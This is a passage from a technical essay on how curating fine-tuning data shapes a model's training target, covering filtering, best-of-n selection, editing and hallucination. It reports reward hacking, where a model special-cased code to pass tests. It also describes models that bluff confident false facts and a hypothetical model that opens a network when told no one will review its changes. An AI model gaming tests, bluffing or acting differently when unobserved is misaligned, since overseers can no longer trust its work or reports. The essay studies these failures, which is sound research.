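| Answer | Before curation | After the careful curator | After the persuaded curator |
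|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 73.3% | 68.0% |
| B | 25% | 26.2% | 24.3% |
| C | 5% | 0.6% | 7.7% |

The persuaded curator rejects 38% of the answers and the careful one only 14%, yet the persuaded curator's dataset has 13 times as much toxic advice. A high rejection rate is not evidence of a better target. Curation changes the target only through the ratios between acceptance rates. A curator who accepted A and B 9% of the time and C 1% of the time would produce the same target as the careful curator, with a tenth as much data.

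A second careful curator whose mistakes were independent of the first one's would cut C to about one answer in 1,500. If both curators overlooked C for the same reason, the second review would remove little more of it.

### Rejecting answers

A filter selects only for the properties it checks. Suppose a program accepts any solution to a maths problem that ends in the right number, and one in ten of the accepted solutions gets there by a lucky guess. A model that imitates the accepted solutions perfectly will always end with the right number, but it will still guess one time in ten.

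Filtering answers also changes how often each prompt appears. A prompt with mostly bad answers loses most of its examples, so the hardest prompts become the rarest. Chaudhry (2026) measured this in *Is it RL or Data?* using a four-billion-parameter model and counting problems that each had a single whole-number answer. The model made 192 attempts at each of 100 problems, and a program kept the correct ones. Of the 100 problems, 34 were hard, but they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 attempts kept, or 7.5%. Five problems dropped out because the model never solved them.

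The filter produced a good target on the other 95 problems, since an optimal imitator of the kept attempts would be right every time. But little of the improvement carried over to new problems of the same kind, where the fine-tuned model scored 69.6%, compared with 67.3% before training. Reinforcement learning with the same problems and checker reached 78.8%, and most of its gain came from hard problems.

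Part of the difference was that reinforcement learning kept sampling from the model as it improved. In a related comparison, three rounds of sampling and filtering recovered about 30% of reinforcement learning's lead. Filtering did better in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), where training only on accepted samples from the current model matched or beat two more elaborate methods. Chaudhry's result comes from one synthetic task and one base model, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is elsewhere.

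### Choosing the best of n

Instead of accepting or rejecting each answer separately, a curator can collect n answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest. Developers often do this with answers sampled from a model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of the winner when no two answers tie:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x)=F(y|x)^n-F^-(y|x)^n$$

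Here F(y|x) is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y|x) is the probability that it scores lower. All n answers must score no higher than y, but they can't all score lower, since then y wouldn't be among them.

Choosing the highest-ranked of n answers gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original one is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. The formula comes from replacing each answer with its rank u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so the divergence between ranks is ln n + (n−1)(−1/n). This is only an upper bound on the divergence between answers, because several ranks can correspond to the same answer, though many researchers have treated it as exact. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats,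 however large n is.

The table applies both results to the drain example.

| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | C's share if the scorer ranks it last | C's share if the scorer ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.0006% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 1.8 | almost zero | 56.0% |
| 64 | 3.2 | almost zero | 96.2% |

The target can be unsafe even when the divergence is small. At n = 16 the bound is about 1.8 nats, but a scorer that ranks C first produces a dataset of mostly toxic answers. Even a good scorer reduces variety. If it ranks the snake first and the plunger second, the best of 16 is the snake 99% of the time.

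The scorer's mistake may also be too rare to notice when n is small. Suppose the snake is worth 1.0, the plunger 0.9 and the toxic mixture −5. Only one answer in 10,000 recommends the mixture, but the scorer ranks it first. The average worth of the winning answer rises from 0.92 at n = 1 to 0.99 at n = 16, then falls to 0.43 at n = 1,000. A curator who tested only small values of n would conclude that more selection is better.

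*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that choosing the best of n answers with an imperfect scorer is vulnerable to this failure when n is large. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge answers by how often they win a comparison rather than by average worth. They find that the weakness remains and propose a variant that provably avoids it. Both papers concern selection when a model answers a user. But if a developer fine-tunes on the selected answers, the distribution of those answers becomes the training target, and a model that matches it perfectly reproduces the scorer's mistakes even though the scorer is no longer used.

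### Editing answers

Rejection and best-of-n selection can only change the proportions of answers that labellers already give. An editor can add new ones. If e(z|x,y) is the probability that the editor turns answer y into z, the target becomes

$$\pi^*(z|x)=\sum_y p(y|x)\,e(z|x,y).$$

An editor who rewrote four out of five toxic answers as plunger advice would leave A at 74%, B at 25% and C at 1%. An editor who added "never mix drain cleaners" to every answer about plungers might create an answer that no labeller wrote. The bound for best-of-n does not cover such edits, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is infinite if labellers would never have written the new text. Someone judging an edited dataset therefore has to treat the editor as another labeller.

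Curators can also edit prompts, which pairs an answer with a prompt that didn't produce it. An experiment in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one incorrect test case, and instructed it to pass the tests even if it had to *special-case* its code, meaning to write in the expected output for a particular input. The model special-cased its code 28% of the time. The researchers then discarded every special-cased solution, checked many of the rest by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples with the instruction deleted from the prompts.

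The fine-tuned model special-cased more often than before on new problems from the same source. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on honest solutions made special-casing less common. The increase probably occurred because the filter checked the final code but kept the reasoning that the instruction had encouraged. About half of the kept examples mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them.

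An optimal model would not special-case on any prompt that still had examples, so the rise reflects what the model learned from a small dataset, not the optimum. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1 already special-cased often and did so less after the same training, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. A curator who inspects only the final answers would still miss the problem, so a dataset's records should include the prompts its answers were originally written for.

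### Dropping prompts

If a curator rejects 99% of the answers to a prompt, the remaining 1% still give the model a target to imitate. Rejecting every answer or deleting the prompt removes the target, so the loss no longer constrains the model's behaviour on that prompt.

Curators who want a safe model can easily overlook the difference between deleting bad answers and replacing them with good ones. Suppose a curator deletes every conversation that mentions bleach. No remaining example recommends a toxic bleach mixture, but none warns against it either. Keeping the question and replacing the bad answer with a warning would teach the model what to say.

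### How close is this to optimising a score?

Filtering looks very different from reinforcement learning, since the model only ever imitates. But Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. Let R(y) be 1 if the curator accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning would maximise J, the share of the model's own answers that the curator accepts. For a single prompt,

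$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}R(y)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(y)\log\pi(y)]+\text{constant}.$$

The second equality rewrites an average over the model's answers as an average over the labellers', which requires that the labellers sometimes give every answer the model can give. The inequality follows from applying u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u, to u = π(y)/p(y). The final expectation is the average log-probability of the accepted answers multiplied by the acceptance rate, so maximising it is ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered dataset.

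The bound is exact when the model matches the original distribution and loosens as the model moves away, so the two objectives can have quite different optima. In Qin and Springenberg's example, the left of two levers succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. If someone pulls them equally often and keeps only the successes, two thirds of the kept examples are pulls of the right lever. A model that imitates these examples succeeds five times in six, while a model trained with reinforcement learning would pull the right lever every time.

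With a bad curator, falling short of the reinforcement learning optimum is an advantage. The persuaded curator accepts C, the toxic mixture, more often than anything else, so a model that maximised acceptance would recommend it every time. Fine-tuning on that curator's dataset also shifts the model toward C, but the resulting model recommends it only 7.7% of the time.

This is because filtering, like other ways of weighting answers, has the same target as maximising a score with a KL penalty, a result that Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) restate in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. For filtering, the score is log a(x,y), and the penalty is for departing from what labellers do.

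This gives less protection when the curator is more selective. Filtering can multiply the share of any kind of example by at most 1 divided by the fraction of examples kept. The persuaded curator keeps 62% of the answers, so no answer's share can grow by more than a factor of 1.62. The curators of s1.1K, a dataset of worked solutions that Qin and Springenberg used, kept about 1,000 of 59,000 examples. If their criteria happened to favour a flaw found in 1% of the pool, that flaw could appear in 59% of the dataset.

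To get closer to reinforcement learning, Qin and Springenberg gave more weight to accepted examples whose probability under the model had risen above their probability under the original source. In the lever example, this makes the model pull the right lever every time. With the persuaded curator, the same weighting, if unrestricted, would lead to C every time.

They tested the method by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on s1.1K. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, a difference of only three problems out of 30. They didn't have the probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions, so they used those of the starting model instead. On a simulated robot kitchen task, the method scored 61.8, compared with 45.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on a selected 5% of the data.

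*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), by another group, compares the method with the group's own alternative. The two behaved similarly during training, but the alternative performed better in the end.

### Curating the same model's answers again and again

Even mild selection has a large effect if developers repeat it. Suppose they train a model on the persuaded curator's dataset, sample new answers from it, show them to the same curator and train again. If each model reached its optimum, C's share would rise from 5% to 34% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

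In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a model repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, which people select from many candidates, favouring those with a higher score r. They prove that t rounds of retraining have the same result as maximising r with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. The penalty shrinks with each round, so the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. In their image experiments, the process also amplified the scorer's biases.

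Mixing in original data limits the drift. If half the data in every round came from the original labellers, C's share in the drain example would settle at about 10%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users whose tastes change as they see the model's outputs. When the model trains only on curated outputs, whichever option has an early advantage eventually dominates, but with enough reference data the system settles at the same outcome wherever it starts. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model against malicious curators.

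### LIMA and its successors

The best-known case for heavy curation is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the others from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. They selected Stack Exchange answers using users' votes and automatic filters for length and style. They picked Reddit examples by hand because the most popular answers there were often jokes or trolling. Selecting by votes on both sites would have produced a helpful target from Stack Exchange but a sarcastic one from Reddit.

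Human judges rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average helpfulness grade by about half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the grade.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a medicine and explained how to give it. Adding just 30 conversations to the dataset raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. A few examples can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal, so each decision to include or omit an example matters more.

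*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a specific reasoning task improved performance on that task far more than fine-tuning on the 1,000 general examples in LIMA. Zhou and colleagues, who created LIMA, had suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style, which was too broad a claim to guide the choice of data.

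Later curators applied the approach to reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers built LIMO. They sampled solutions to 2,125 mathematics problems from three models, chose the highest-scoring solution to each, and kept the 800 top-ranked problem-solution pairs. This combines best-of-n selection with discarding 62% of the prompts. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 curated examples are often enough to improve reasoning, and that adding more sometimes hurts. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of training updates, more passes over a small set beat fewer passes over a larger one.

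The best training examples depend on the model. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that examples to which the model already assigned high probability gave faster early gains, especially in small models. Less likely examples became more useful for larger models with enough training. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that curators of reasoning datasets rely heavily on strong reasoning models to filter for difficulty and diversity. Neither filter checks whether the designers would want a model to imitate the answer.

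At larger scales, automatic selection often makes little difference to benchmark scores. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested selection methods on two pools of about a million examples and found that almost none significantly beat random choice. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) also found that selection often failed to beat random choice consistently, and that it could cost more than training on everything. These results concern average performance, and a filter can change the target while barely changing the average. The careful curator cuts toxic advice from 5% to 0.6%, but the score on a benchmark with one drain question in a thousand would hardly change.

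## When the model lacks the labeller's knowledge or skill

Curators usually check whether an answer is good, but seldom whether the model being trained has the knowledge and skill the labeller used to write it. If the model lacks either, training on even flawless answers can teach it to make confident claims it has no basis for, or to try methods it can't carry out.

### Guessing a fact and then acting on it

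Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. A support agent looks up the order on another screen and writes, "It left our warehouse on Tuesday." The dataset records the question and the reply, but not what was on the screen. Call that hidden fact h. Over many such examples, the labellers' distribution of answers is an average over everything they might have seen:

$$\pi^E(y|x)=\sum_h P(h|x)\,\pi^E(y|x,h)$$

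A model at the population optimum matches this average. Sampling from it is like drawing an h at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then replying as an agent who had seen it. If equal numbers of parcels leave on each of the five weekdays, the model names the wrong day four times in five, in the agent's confident tone, even though every recorded reply was true. It also never asks for an order number, because the agents never needed one. More examples don't help, because no prompt contains the missing information.

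*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites Leo Gao and John Schulman, among others, for the conjecture that imitation teaches models to make up facts in this way.

A model's guess can also make its later predictions wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The labeller knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on these records without that information picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every opened box in the data held the prize, even though the correct probability is still one half. Similarly, a model that has written "Tuesday" then writes what an agent would write after seeing "Tuesday", such as a promise of delivery on Thursday.

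The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, so the choice gives no information about where the prize was. But as Ortega and colleagues point out, this requires knowing the causal structure, including the fact that something hidden guided the labeller. A customer's correction does narrow down the date, because it is evidence from outside the model. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, a model trained through interaction can match or nearly match the labeller's average performance over time.

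Developers can also add the order record to the prompt. This works for the facts they remember to include, but people rely on a lot of knowledge they never write down. If developers overlook something, the model will fill the gap with a guess and give no sign that information was missing.

### Facts in the labeller's memory

The hidden fact may instead be something the labeller remembers. This case is easier in principle, because the question determines the answer, so an ideal model with unlimited data would learn to give it. But a real model that never learned the fact in pretraining is in much the same position as in the parcel example.

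Suppose labellers know the answers to 95% of questions and write "I don't know" for the other 5%. The model knows 40%, all of which the labellers know too, and it can't tell which of the remaining questions the labellers could answer. Within that remaining 60%, labellers admit ignorance in 5 cases out of 60, or 8.3% of the time. The best imitation available to the model does the same and guesses otherwise. If each unfamiliar question has ten equally plausible answers, the results are:

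| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Best imitation by this model | 45.5% | 49.5% | 5% |
| Model that answers only what it knows | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The imitator sounds as knowledgeable as its labellers, but more than half of its assertions are false. Its loss is still much lower than an honest model's. On an unfamiliar question, the imitator's expected loss is about 2.40 nats, compared with 4.23 nats for a model that says "I don't know" 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% over the ten answers. By comparison, halving the toxic advice in the blocked-drain example raised the loss by only 0.010 nats.

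The labellers can also lack knowledge that the model has. If the labellers could answer 40% of the questions and the model could answer 95%, a perfect imitator would respond "I don't know" to 60% of them, most of which it could have answered. This is less dangerous than bluffing, but it wastes the model's knowledge and could lead developers to underestimate that knowledge.

Differences in skill cause the same problem. A labeller who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator, so a weaker model that imitates the labeller will use one too seldom. A model that is better at arithmetic than its labeller will use one too often. One model can have both problems, since it may know more than its labellers about some subjects and less about others.

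### What happens when models train on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first asked it each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model hadn't learned most of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, its accuracy on other questions fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. The harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned, and it extended to kinds of question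 that weren't in the training data. This is consistent with the model learning a habit of guessing, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the late decline without reducing accuracy at the early stopping point. But keeping only the facts the model knew best was too strict. Training on those facts gave a score of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on facts the model knew less reliably.

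Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" to use when it doesn't know the answer. This guess is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss across all unfamiliar examples. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct letters were evenly spread among the familiar questions, but among the unfamiliar ones half were B and half were C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

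In another test, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mainly when a new question was unfamiliar. They trained another copy on the same number of "I don't know" answers without matching them to unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. A labeller who wants to teach a model to admit ignorance therefore has to know what that model doesn't know.

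Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, through the choice of reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 60% likely to be right. Models trained this way abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining also scored −3 in training, models guessed instead.

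### Forgetting, as distinct from bluffing

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of error, where a model gives wrong answers to questions it used to get right. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. There was no such fall when they trained it only on known facts.

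To find out why, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the same number with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Names that were partly random fell in between. The model knew none of these facts beforehand, so the difference suggests that learning to answer without knowledge was not the only cause of the damage.

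Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory in which each subject has an internal representation. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two representations. The representation of a random identifier overlaps little with Milan's, so learning a fact about the identifier has little effect on the answer for Milan.

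This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing, which might also spread more easily between prompts that look alike. It doesn't bear on the parcel argument, which concerns facts the model never knew. The target also isn't at fault when the model forgets where Milan is, since no example said that Milan was in Greece.

They tested two remedies. One is to update only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the rest. In the controlled test, this preserved the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. The other is *self-distillation*, which adds a KL penalty for departing from an earlier copy of the same model. With this penalty, the model still learned nearly all the new facts, and accuracy on the old ones fell only about 2 points from its peak. Both remedies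 also worked with Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset.

### Keeping the answers within what the model knows

Long answers mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, so relabelling whole answers is too crude. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, instead edit individual claims. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. Another model splits a recorded answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
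2. The model to be trained answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The other model rewrites the recorded answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

They applied this to 3,468 crowd-written conversations and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the results. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge remained. In the model's biographies of 500 people, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56.2%. On a broader set of 500 subjects, it rose from 76.6% to 84.2%.

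The table compares these remedies with the ordinary fine-tuning that each group ran. Some of the figures follow from the reported percentages.

| Remedy | What improved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel unknown facts "I don't know" | Wrong answers fell from 57.0% of questions to 22.4% | Right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% |
| Update attention layers only (Alpaca) | Accuracy on known facts fell 0.9 points from its peak instead of 7.4 | Judges preferred its answers 47.2% of the time instead of 50.5% |
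| Self-distillation (Alpaca) | The same accuracy fell 1.7 points instead of 7.4 | Developers must run a second, frozen model during training |
| Recall Rewrite (biographies) | Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000 | Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252 |

The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused mostly where ordinary fine-tuning had led the model to make things up, but it also refused needlessly. In an instruction-following test, it turned down 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. The procedure needs many model calls for every answer, and Becker and colleagues think it is currently more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large datasets.

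An approach that takes less work is to train the model on its own answers, on the assumption that they contain only information it has already learned. In tests, this was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because those answers already contained invented facts.

They also varied the share of known claims while keeping the numbers of full answers and refusals in the training data fixed. Support for the biographies barely rose, from 39.1% when none of the claims requiring knowledge were known to 39.5% when half were, but reached 51.8% when all were. Refusals rose from 4 to 13 to 214, although each dataset contained 302. This fits Kang and colleagues' result, since refusals can mark the limits of a model's knowledge only if the other answers stay within those limits. The three datasets also differed in the number of claims per answer, and the researchers ran this comparison on only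 one model.

### A robot that can only work slowly

A model can know everything the labeller knows and still be unable to do what the labeller does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who successfully stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time, while the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. The designers would want it to stack slowly, which the person never does.

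Suppose the robot fails with probability q and otherwise stacks slowly. One direction of the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{human}) = q\ln\frac{q}{0.05} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0}.$$

The second term is infinite unless q = 1, meaning the robot knocks the pile over every time. The only finite value is therefore ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. By this measure, a robot that always fails is the best available imitator, even though the person it imitates nearly always succeeds.

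Fine-tuning uses the other direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{robot}) = 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{q}.$$

This is infinite whatever q is, because the robot never stacks quickly. The loss is therefore the same for a robot that always succeeds slowly as for one that usually fails.

A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so a closer analogy is a robot whose quick attempts work 1% of the time and otherwise knock the pile over. Its expected loss is lowest, at about 4.38 nats, when it always tries to be quick and so fails 99% of the time. If it stacks slowly half the time, it succeeds about fifty times as often, but its loss rises to 5.07 nats.

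A strong labeller may solve a problem in two lines when a small language model would need a page of trial and error. If the model imitates the labeller, it will write two confident lines and get the answer wrong.

Christiano concludes that an imitation objective doesn't by itself guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do, because the result depends on how the system approximates behaviour it can't match. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he suggests that the person adapt too, by doing the task in a way that an evaluator can't tell apart from the robot's. With the blocks, the person would demonstrate slow stacking. A labeller could similarly write out the steps that a model needs in mathematics.

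His scheme works only for abilities that the labeller and the model share, which he calls the "intersection". A person who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl share no way to move. The labeller also has to learn what the model can do, much as Recall Rewrite requires finding out what the model knows.

### Labellers the model can match, and labellers it can't

A labeller is *realisable* for a model if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the labeller's behaviour exactly. The person stacking blocks is not realisable for the robot. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much realisability matters for language models.

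To get a realisable labeller, they improved a model with reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the labeller's answers. They did this for an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In every case the fine-tuned copy matched its labeller.

For comparison, they trained the puzzle model on correct solutions supplied with the dataset. They trained the model for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets more than 95% of those problems right. These answers were better than the realisable labellers' answers but less effective as training data. Both fine-tuned models fell well short of their labellers. On puzzles with larger numbers, the puzzle model also did much worse than the copy trained on a realisable labeller's answers. Training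 the GSM8K model on DeepSeek's answers lowered its score on a general knowledge test by more than 2 points, compared with at most half a point for the realisable labeller's answers.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of realisability. The realisable labellers were descended from the models they taught, so their answers also resembled the models' own in style. Nobody showed that the small models couldn't represent the other labellers' answers, which may only have been harder to learn.

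Zhang and colleagues also prove that the problem can arise with a single short answer, so it doesn't depend on errors building up over a long task. In their proof, the labeller and the best available model are both always right, but they give different answers. The labeller's usual answer is one the model can't produce, and an answer it can produce appears only once in C examples. For a model choosing among |Π| possible policies, the error rate after N examples is at least on the order of

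$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C\ln|\Pi|}{N}\right\}.$$

Suppose there are 50 prompts, the model has two possible answers to each, and C is 1,000. Then there are 2⁵⁰ policies, and ln|Π| is about 35. Ignoring constant factors, the developer needs about 35,000 examples to learn 50 answers. In the block-stacking example, the person never stacks slowly, so C is infinite and no number of recordings is enough.

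One alternative is *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained on the probabilities the labeller assigns to them. It gave no advantage with realisable labellers. With others, it can teach the model to choose well among the answers it can give, but only if the labeller's probabilities rank those answers sensibly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of two 7-billion-parameter labellers, its score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one and to only 27.1% with the other. The method minimises KL(model‖labeller), and the block-stacking robot's best policy under that objective was to fail every time.

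A model can do nearly as well as its labeller without copying it closely, as long as the differences have little effect on the result. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its answers. The total variation distance between the two models' distributions of answer length alone was about 30%, but their accuracy on competition problems differed by only 5.5 points.

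It is hard to predict which labeller will suit a model. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairings of labeller and model, and found that labellers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse results than QwQ-32B, one of the models used to produce *Olmo 3*'s data. The paper found no simple rule based on size or model family.

In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), several labellers answered the same prompts. The strongest, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test, but the model trained on its answers scored 19.7, the lowest of the group. That model's reasoning was about as long as Kimi-K3's but not as good. A model can also fall short of a labeller its own size. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a small model trained on puzzle solutions from a same-sized labeller did worse than the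 labeller at every number of examples and training steps tried.

### Aligned for which model?

Imitating the block-stacking recordings meets Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, because an ideal robot that works as quickly and as well as the person would get the lowest possible loss. The real robot can't match the person, and it gets its own lowest loss by failing at the task. Blaming the robot instead of the objective wouldn't help a developer who has to train that robot.

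It is more useful to call a dataset outer aligned *for a particular model*, based on what the best imitation available to that model would do. Which imitations are available depends on the model's knowledge as well as its size. Bluffing would then count against the dataset, even though Hubinger's standard allows honest mistakes. A model that picks a date at random and states it as fact isn't trying to tell the truth, even if the date is right.

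Some datasets, such as the parcel replies, are bad targets for every model that sees only the prompts, however large it is. But a dataset whose answers depend on the labeller's memory or skill can be a good target only for models that share enough of both. Becker and colleagues therefore made separate versions of the same conversations for Qwen 3 4B and for *Olmo 3*'s 7-billion-parameter model.

A developer who approves a dataset for one model should therefore check it again before using it to train a smaller or newer model. An "I don't know" that was honest for the old model may train the newer one to hide something it knows.

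## Can a finite dataset be outer aligned when deployment differs?

Suppose a model shares all its labellers' knowledge and skill, and every recorded answer is exactly what the designers want. The dataset still covers a limited number of prompts, and users will send others. Under the strictest definition, this limited coverage alone prevents almost every dataset from being outer aligned.

### A tie for the lowest loss

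The sample loss is an average over the N recorded pairs of prompts and answers:

$$\hat\ell(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(y_i|x_i)$$

The argument has five steps:

1. Take any model with the lowest possible sample loss.
2. Pick a prompt that isn't in the dataset. Change the model's answer to that prompt and leave all its other answers alone.
3. The sum has no term for that prompt, so the loss stays the same and the altered model is also optimal.
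4. Make the new answer one that only a model working against its designers would give, if such an answer exists.
5. At least one optimal model is now misaligned. Hubinger's test requires every optimal model to be trying to do what the designers want, so the objective fails.

For example, suppose a dataset contains 10,000 flawless answers to prompts about running an office network, but no prompt in which a user mentions that nobody will review tonight's changes and then asks for a firewall update. One optimal model would update the firewall properly if it received that prompt. Another would open the network to a stranger, but it gives the same answers as the first model to all 10,000 prompts in the dataset, so the two have exactly the same loss. Adding the missing prompt to the dataset would rule out the second model, but not a third that opens the network only in response to a message about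 the weekend.

A dataset can be an exception to this argument if it covers every prompt the model can receive. For example, a lift controller with forty buttons needs only forty recorded answers. A dataset can also be an exception if no harmful answer is possible, as with a model that only chooses between two typefaces. A chat assistant can give harmful answers, and it can receive too many different prompts for a dataset to cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

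Step 2 assumes that training could produce the altered model. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may be impossible to change one answer without changing the others at all. But the argument needs only one bad model that ties, and something close to a tie occurs in practice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models became misaligned on unrelated questions after 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code, while stopping at step 8 preserved both task performance and alignment.

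Using the population loss instead helps with any prompt the collection process would eventually supply, but the argument still holds for prompts the process would never supply, even with unlimited data.

### Memorising the recorded answers

A minimal sample loss determines the model's answers to prompts in the dataset, but those answers needn't match the labellers' distribution. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that minimising this loss means copying the recorded frequencies in every situation the dataset contains. Most fine-tuning prompts have only one recorded answer, so the optimal model memorises that answer and gives it 100% of the time.

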